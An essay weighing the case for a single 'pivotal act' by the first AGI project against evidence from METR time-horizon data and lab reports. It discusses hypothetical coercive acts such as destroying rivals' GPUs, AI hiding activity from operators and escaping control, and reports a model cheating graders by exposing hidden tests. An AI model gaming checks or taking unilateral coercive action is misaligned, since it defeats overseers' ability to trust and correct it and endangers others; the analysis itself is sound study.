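# What evidence from 2023 to 2026 says about the case for a single decisive AI act

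## The case for a single decisive act and its premises

A decisive act, which most writers on AI risk call a pivotal act, is one deliberate action by one actor, large enough to end the period in which rival AI projects could cause catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the idea its best-known form. He argued that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, will have to use it to stop everyone else, because otherwise a less careful project will soon build a second AGI that kills everybody. Critics, above all the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, answer that it would be safer to reach the same change of course through a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions take many actions.

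Most of this exchange took place in 2021 and 2022, largely on the forum LessWrong. The participants had few measurements to rely on and disagreed about what future ones would show.

### The argument as Yudkowsky made it

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), deliberately limits the term to actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. One reason was a concern about research funding. Almost any project can be linked to the fate of the world by some chain of reasoning, so a loose definition would let people present comfortable work as vital.

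The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck with a few aces, where red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are lethal ones. Slowing the deal by 1% makes no significant difference, but a card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. By this standard, neither a cure for cancer nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is pivotal. Copying fifty researchers into software that runs them 10,000 times faster is pivotal, since they could do decades of alignment research in a few days. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is a borderline case. The definition doesn't require a single actor or an attack on anyone.

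The narrower idea comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argues that deciding not to build AGI will not work, because GPUs (the chips on which AI runs) are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He expects that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, and that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they will only delay this. He also argues that building a weak, harmless system will not work, because it would not stop a laboratory that catches up six months later from building a dangerous one. His example was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he thought disdained all talk of AGI safety. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, someone must use it for a very large task that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

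His usual example of such a task is "burn all GPUs", using nanomachines that track down the chips. He does not advocate it. Respectable people won't discuss any of the acts he thinks would work, so he chose a substitute that he could disown and that slightly overstates how much power the real act would need.

Yudkowsky thinks a laboratory could not do something gentler, because anything strong enough to stop every other project in the world is also strong enough to be dangerous. He concludes that no "pivotal weak act" exists. Like a nuclear core, the system would stay safe only as long as its design held. Its operators would also have to succeed on the first real attempt, since a failure at that level of power would leave nobody to try again.

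Yudkowsky used the idea of a single decisive act mainly to show how hard alignment is, though readers sometimes take it for a plan. He expected existing methods to fail, even though he would accept an AGI that carried out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Six premises

The argument rests on six claims about the world. The speed, offence and no-alternative premises make a decisive act necessary, while the lead, means and trust premises make it possible. If an act is necessary but impossible, the argument no longer supports one and instead becomes a reason to stop AI development earlier or to despair, which is roughly the position Yudkowsky reached.

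The speed premise is that AI will go from manageable to overwhelming too fast for institutions to respond. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* illustrates this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Without this premise, earlier and weaker systems would have prompted laws, inspections and better safety methods by the time rivals caught up two years later. The argument would then need a separate reason to believe that those rivals would destroy the world.

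The offence premise is that once several actors have such AI, any one of them can cause a catastrophe that defenders cannot stop. It depends on offence dominance, meaning that attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. If defenders can stop such attacks, the first project can let its rivals catch up and put its effort into protection.

The premise needs an attack that takes few resources or is easy to hide, as well as offence dominance. Nuclear weapons heavily favour the attacker, yet only about nine states have them, because building them takes scarce material and a large, visible effort. Supporters of the premise reply that an attacker chooses where to strike, so one undefended weakness is enough. But by the same reasoning, Russia should have overrun Ukraine. Some sympathisers on LessWrong concede that the argument fails as stated if defence is workable and takeoff is decentralised,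 with the best system never far ahead of the next best. Many roughly aligned AIs could then hold off even the strongest attacker, provided they did not collude. These sympathisers doubt that the world will turn out that way.

The no-alternative premise is that agreements, regulation and shared defences would come too late or fail. Critch disagrees with Yudkowsky on this premise. Without it, the act is one option among several, and probably the most dangerous.

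One premise is that a single project will have a long enough lead to act before others can match it. Yudkowsky's figures for the time available range from six months to three years. The lead has to be long enough for the project to make its AGI safe and carry out the act, but a longer lead also leaves more time for alternatives to the act. If there is no lead, several projects reach the threshold together, and none can act without the others acting too.

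The means premise is that the leading project's AI could stop all rival projects, which is a demanding standard. Skeptics pointed to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers probably had the resources of two states and knew the target equipment exactly, yet the worm destroyed only perhaps a tenth of the machines. An AI that relied on nanomachines would first need factories to make them, and in 2022 even ordinary electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, with some taking a year. If the premise is false, attempting a decisive act reveals the project's intentions and leaves competitors operating.

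The last premise, the trust premise, is that the leading project could rely on its AI to carry out the act and nothing else. If this is false, carrying out the act would itself cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. *AGI Ruin* mostly argues against this premise, at least for the methods of 2022.

### Critch's objections and the replies

Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) describes what happens, in the years before any act, to an organisation that plans to shut down its competitors by force, whether through hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, mass media campaigns or threats. Critch argues that such an organisation has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world, and that outsiders stop trusting it. As it grows, its own staff stop trusting each other, and once it holds a powerful technology they feel pressure to use it before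 somebody stops them. Staff also leave and talk, so other laboratories learn that the organisation is willing to invade their property, begin to fear for their physical safety, and race harder.

Critch also disputes the reasoning. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first group must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He says that well before AGI, a leading company will have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential, skeptical outsiders, who can then help to regulate. He wants humanity to have ways of disabling runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build them.

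In the LessWrong comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Yudkowsky replied that this "sounds obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to try something easier first, getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. A commenter whom Critch addresses as John made what seems to be the better point, that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than those of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that John was still judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it, and that the fear and panic come years before the act.

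Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) gives an "AI immune system" as an example of the alternative. In this example, the internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, and the result of a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch argues that attempting the process is safer because it proceeds piecemeal and does not alarm others about a laboratory trying to change the whole world by itself, though he does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination.

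Replying under that post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored, and whether this was a world dictatorship and would stay friendly. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening, and that a vague proposal only sounds less frightening. His criticism holds against the example, since an immune system with that much reach needs a great deal of coercion. It is weaker against the general claim that change can come through many actors.

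Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and said people should pursue one if it is the likeliest route to success. But he did not want Critch to make pivotal acts unmentionable, because if the world turned out to need one, nobody would have thought carefully about it. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer", since a cautious policy can be less likely to cause harm yet more likely to be followed by it. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Bensinger expected the first AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process came first, and on that assumption any delay to the careful projects is dangerous.

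Other critics thought that the definition biases the search because it counts only game-changing events. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding layers of protection at many points, and these critics argued that the definition leaves out most work of that kind. Bensinger thought this argument was too general to guide anyone on AI, which might be the one exception. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, including that AGI could be lethal and that the world needs a large change of course. They disagree mostly about whether there is an alternative to a single decisive act, and underlying that, about how much warning the world will get.

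### Fast, discontinuous and local takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who call a takeoff "fast" may mean any of three things.

A fast takeoff is short in calendar time. A takeoff is discontinuous if it contains jumps, and continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the last. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of all the others. A takeoff can have one of these properties without the others. If every large developer uses AI to speed up its research and progress doubles in twelve months, then six, then three, the takeoff is fast and continuous but need not be local. If one researcher publishes an insight that everybody copies within weeks, there is a jump but nobody gains a lasting lead. A developer that grows slightly faster than its competitors for a decade can end up far ahead without any jump.

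The speed premise requires a fast takeoff, and the lead premise requires one that is at least somewhat local. Neither strictly requires a discontinuity, although a jump inside one laboratory would make the takeoff both fast and local. Speed also affects how large an advantage a lead gives. A hypothetical developer three months ahead would be about 19% more capable than its rivals if ability on some scale doubled every year, and eight times as capable if it doubled every month. A fast but entirely smooth takeoff could therefore still leave one project briefly able to overpower the rest.

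The fullest argument about speed and continuity is Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written conversation from that September. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3 to 4% that Christiano cited for recent years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore change the world faster than at any time on record. Christiano writes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then.

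Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for a doubling this abrupt, adjusting for the slower growth of earlier centuries. One candidate, a doubling in the 300 years after 1300, did not qualify because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

Yudkowsky rejected the test. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year and then everyone to die within seconds. He argued that regulation and slow adoption would hold the economy back until some system was strong enough to bypass the bureaucracy. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does not shorten the years of approval.

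This argument assumes that a small increase in capability can have a very large effect if it crosses a threshold. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows without limit at 1.001, though the two piles are almost identical. By the same reasoning, an AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators behaves well, but one that can hide all of it may act against them. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

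Christiano replied that whatever the world-ending system does, earlier systems could have done nearly the same thing. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence within a day, he argued, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first. He expected that when AI overtook human researchers, it would be about as fast as they were and would take about a year to double its impact. Yudkowsky thought this assumed that everybody already knows the right path and invests in it. He cited the first atomic pile and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which were odd prototypes outside the main areas of investment.

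Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky's view predicts wild events at the end but makes almost no predictions about what happens before then. Their forecasts for Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, support this complaint. Christiano guessed that its revenue would climb to somewhere under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two.

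Christiano and Yudkowsky did find some places where their views predict different things. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment and revenue in AI before the end, and Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He later allowed that it could happen, but added that he thought everybody would still die. They also agreed that 10% growth in world output in a single year, clearly due to AI, would fit Christiano's view.

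World output is a crude measure of AI progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part is 1% of output and triples in a year, it adds two percentage points to growth, which a recession could hide. Steady technical progress can therefore fail the four-year test. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also treats economic growth as an overrated measure. Direct measures of AI ability, which became available after 2021, are better suited to settling whether progress is continuous.

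### How much an observation should count

An observation supports one view over another only to the extent that the first view made it more likely. The odds form of Bayes' rule puts a number on this:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under view A ÷ its probability under view B)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here A is the continuous view, and B is a late-threshold view like Yudkowsky's, in which the decisive change comes near the end. The observation is that early trends in AI ability are smooth. Suppose, for illustration only, that its probability is 0.9 under the continuous view and 0.6 under the late-threshold view, which also allows for years of ordinary progress first. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who began at even odds moves to 3 to 2, which raises their probability for the continuous view from 50% to 60%. Someone who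 began at 20% moves to about 27%.

On the same numbers, an early jump has a probability of 0.1 under the continuous view and 0.4 under the late-threshold view, so it would shift the odds by a factor of four toward a late threshold. A smooth curve is weaker evidence, since it shifts the odds toward the continuous view by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent smooth benchmarks would give a combined factor of about 7.6, but the factors can't simply be multiplied when the scores come from five tests of the same few models, because those scores are far from independent.

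Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the probabilities he and Yudkowsky gave for an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, success would favour his view by a factor of two, while failure would favour Christiano's by only about 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84). AI systems reached the standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

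Christiano had written in advance that success might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. In the same post he called the bet a poor test of continuity, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate. Neither man had thought about the bet for long. The factor of two is a fair way to score the two forecasters, but it is less reliable as evidence about how AI will develop.

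Three kinds of measurement are relevant to several premises. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The AI developer Anthropic keeps its own version (AECI), which includes unreleased models. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. For each premise, the table lists observations that supporters should consider more likely, or less likely, than opponents should.

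| Premise | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time horizons or ECI scores break sharply upward from their trend; AI-driven research doubles its output in months | Strong systems spend years in wide use while laws and safeguards change alongside them |
| Lead | The gap between the first developer and the second widens, above all when unreleased models count | Rivals match each advance within a few months |
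| Offence | Damage from attacks keeps growing after defenders have the same AI; novices get large uplift in work with pathogens | Defenders with the same AI repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them |
| Means | An AI disables well-defended, isolated systems at many organisations at once | Attacks succeed mainly on neglected systems, and physical work stays slow |
| Trust | Tests capable of exposing disobedience find none, even when the stakes are high | AI agents exceed their instructions, or evaluators cannot tell whether they would |
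| No-alternative | Serious incidents lead to no binding rules, and agreements collapse | Laboratories with dangerous capabilities restrict them and warn governments, and defences arrive before the harm |

The full conclusion, that an act is both necessary and possible, needs all six premises. If each had a probability of 0.8 and they were independent, the probability that all six were true would be only about 26%. Those numbers are again illustrative, and the premises are not independent. For example, a very fast takeoff would support the speed premise, enlarge any existing lead and leave less time for agreements, but it would also give the leading project less time to check whether it could trust its AI.

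If a laboratory discovered that it could build an AI capable of destroying every competing project, that would be evidence for several premises at once. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considered this case in the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. The discovery should persuade the laboratory that takeoff is fast and that existing regulation was insufficient, since regulation had not prevented it from getting there. The absence of any such laboratory is much weaker evidence against those premises, because both views expect many years without one.

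## Time horizons as a measure of how AI ability grows

Christiano and Yudkowsky had no good record of AI ability over time when they argued about takeoff in 2021. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began publishing such a record in March 2025, as a chart of time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to prompt people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, to call for a slowdown in AI development.

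### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures each task's length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can. A task usually gets about four attempts. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For the 29% of tasks without valid human times, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

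The AI then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, a is higher for more capable AIs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero at even odds, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which the right side is zero. At an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the task length at which the right side equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

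METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of the name. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

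The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most work, because each one is self-contained and a program can score it.

### From a few minutes to a working week

METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the best available models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the expanded set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

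A time horizon that doubles every m months grows by a factor of 2^(12/m) in a year, so modest changes in m make a large difference to annual growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original chart, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
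| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

If growth were steadily exponential, the doubling time would be the same from any starting date. METR's doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, so growth seems to have sped up around 2024. Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But the doubling time also shortens on the old tasks, from 196 days since 2019 to 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024, so the new tasks account for only part of the apparent acceleration.

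By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models' time horizons precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revisits a January prediction that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40. Within weeks of that prediction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

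METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the newest models could do almost all of them. Estimates of how long the tasks take people were also least certain for the long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. In May, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

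### The November 2026 update

METR published its next large update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. Its full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, models reached the upper end of Cotra's range more than a month early, though on a different set of tasks.

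METR also tested judgement. An AI that automates research has to choose what to study and recognise a good result, and no program can easily mark either. In one task the models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another they rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. (In September, METR (2026) had used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release.)

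Sources disagree about how well models did on the evaluation-design task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement, which is harder to reconcile with METR's quoted wording. That wording is probably the better guide, and it suggests that models went from clearly inadequate to marginal in about a year.

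That is real progress, but nobody can yet express it as a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish. Other employers' tests have had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them led Epoch's capability index.

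### Reliability, and an act that gets one attempt

A 50% success rate is useful to someone who can check the output and try again, but a decisive act has to work the first time. The relevant measure is therefore the length of task an AI can complete almost every time.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. These two points fix the curve. Going from 12 hours to 70 minutes shortens the task by a factor of 10.3, which is 3.36 halvings, and the log-odds rise from 0 to 1.39. The slope is therefore

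b = 1.39 ÷ 3.36 ≈ 0.41 per doubling

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.66, which lowers the log-odds by about 0.415. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of about 4.60. Starting from even odds at 12 hours, reaching that rate takes about 11.1 halvings (4.60 / 0.415), which shortens the task to roughly 20 seconds. The same calculation gives about 18 minutes at 90% and 5 minutes at 95%.

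The 20-second figure comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond what the data can support. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate. The curve also has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't be adjusted separately. As a result, an AI that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limits.

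*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans, and finds that the two rank models similarly on a set of mathematical programming problems. Their estimates diverge at high reliability. An exponential curve through Opus 4.6's 80% point gives a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes, and one through its 50% point gives about 10 minutes. With either type of curve, the 99% horizon is a small fraction of the 50% horizon, probably well under an hour for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

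Extrapolated to longer tasks, the same slope would give Opus 4.6 about an 18% chance on a task of 160 hours, roughly a working month. An attacker who can choose among many targets might accept those odds, but a project that must disable every rival at once could not. The shallow slope therefore supports the offence premise more than the means premise.

METR's figures describe an agent working alone, whereas a careful project would add human review and have several AIs check each other's work. But an AI tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI repeated a task, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeating a task that the AI can't do therefore helps less than its average success rate suggests. A project could find out which tasks those are by rehearsing, but nobody can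 fully rehearse stopping every other AI project in the world.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If so, the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by about 40 months, at 3.6 months for each of the 11.1 doublings between them. A delay that long would matter to someone who has to act before rivals catch up.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

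METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty for the AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and let the AIs' results determine how hard each task was. To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their predictions were better than those of a standard version of METR's model on all twelve of their measures.

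The relationship is close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. For an AI, a 20-minute task is barely harder than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their direct estimates of each AI's ability, rescaled to minutes, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of literal task length.

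The time horizon can therefore jump or stall while AI ability improves at a constant rate. It jumps where longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones, and stalls where they are much harder. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason to expect tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours to continue the straight line.

Another statistician, Jonas Moss, has asked whether the data can show an exponential at all. In a LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), Moss fitted four reasonable models of progress to the 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. Moss thinks METR gets the main story right but that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An error that large would make the result of the reliability calculation above uninformative.

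*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits the data from the first version of METR's chart with a curve that makes a plateau plausible. METR's response to proposals like this is that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR had also seen no slowdown. Since the first version of the chart, the horizon has grown from about an hour to about a working week, so a plateau has not started yet, though one may still come.

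Small choices of method affect the estimates more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough to test the AIs. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction equals about five weeks of progress.

METR has found exponential trends in other fields too, though the time horizons differ greatly in length. A critic in Transformer, a publication on AI, argues that the other benchmarks share the same sources of error: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI developers train their models for all of them. This seems a good reason not to count the other trends as independent support, but it does not explain why the models keep succeeding at longer tasks within METR's own set.

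### Runs that only look like successes

A model can fool the program that marks its task. METR looks for this with keyword searches and language models, and several people review the flagged runs. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it treated the runs with cheating.

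Suppose an AI appears to succeed at half of all 12-hour tasks, but a fifth of those successes are false. Its true success rate at that length is 40%, so the log of the odds is about −0.41 instead of 0. By the slope derived above, doubling the task length lowers the log odds by that amount, so the true horizon is about 6 hours, not 12. If every generation of models cheated equally often, correcting for it would shift the whole trend line down without changing the growth rate. If newer models cheat more and METR catches a constant share, the trend looks steeper than it is.

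Some successes achieved without cheating would also fail a stricter test, since METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not only whether it passes automatic checks. The cheating is also evidence about the trust premise, because an AI pursued a good score by means that its instructions ruled out.

### OpenAI's and Google's data on internal work

Ramez Naam makes the most ambitious attack on the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares it with data on how well AI handles real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. METR had not measured all the models he needed, so he estimated the missing horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gave the best AI an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1, 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal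 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI published its data on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be accurate, but someone who read only the September one would expect a much higher success rate on tasks of a few hours.

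These figures allow a rough check on Naam. If the 46% and his 12 minutes describe similar models, success inside OpenAI falls with a slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length, almost the same as for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. The 50% horizon inside OpenAI would be a little over two hours, so real tasks would be harder than METR's tasks of the same length. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a working week is about 20 times as long, a far smaller gap than the factor of 133.

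Naam answers several objections in an addendum. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for estimating horizons. This objection has some force, because an error in converting index scores to horizons could make METR's chart look wrong even if it is accurate. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that its models set the frontier estimate while the internal data describe weaker models. Naam's comparison of matched models avoids most of this problem and gives lower ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

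A third objection is that some of the tasks employees assign are impossible. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of them. To reach 80% overall, the AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest, which means odds of success of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On Opus 4.6's slope, this alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of ten, but the 50% horizon by a factor of less than two. It is hard to give much weight to ratios at 80% without knowing how many of the tasks were feasible.

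There is little dispute that models do worse on real work than on benchmark tasks. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, and METR has long described its tasks as cleaner than real work. The speed premise depends more on whether time horizons on real work are growing at the same rate as on the benchmark. A 20-fold gap is about 4.3 doublings, or 16 months at the current pace, so a constant gap would only delay the predicted progress by that long. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues for another year, it will be good evidence that the benchmark trend overstates progress in research.

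### What the trend means for the speed premise

The record so far fits a fast, continuous takeoff better than a discontinuous one. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from one working week to one working year, about 2,000 hours, in 20 months. Starting from the two hours that OpenAI's internal data suggest, reaching one working year would take three years, provided the horizon on real work doubles at the same rate. Both periods are short by the standards of legislation, so the trend supports part of the speed premise even without a sudden jump.

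On Opus 4.6's slope, the time horizon has to double about 6.7 times for the average success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 20% to 80%, which takes two years at the current pace. Someone tracking month-long tasks would therefore get some warning, because AI would succeed at some of them well before it could do them reliably. This is roughly what Christiano's view predicts, and the data should move people modestly towards it.

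But an average over many tasks can rise smoothly while individual tasks change abruptly. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third, so one model may always fail at a task that the next routinely completes. The speed premise may depend on one such task, such as escaping control or carrying out AI research without human help. If a plan has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, an error rate of 1% per step gives almost no chance of success. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% gives a 37% chance, and cutting it to 0.01% gives 90%. These two improvements are equal on a logarithmic scale, so a chart of the error rate would show nothing unusual. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, too, a steady change in one quantity produces an abrupt change in the outcome.

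Measuring time horizons at a fixed success rate may hide the point at which AI matches people on tasks of any length. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could match them at some length while succeeding much less than half the time. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* (2026) argues for this reason that METR's trend probably understates progress towards human level, and estimates that models would reach it in 2026. If the horizon is instead defined as the longest task on which AI still matches people, it becomes infinite once AI's success rate starts no lower than theirs and falls no faster with length. That could happen while the 50% horizon kept doubling at the same rate. The estimate is sensitive to how well METR measured its human testers, but the argument about the definition is sound.

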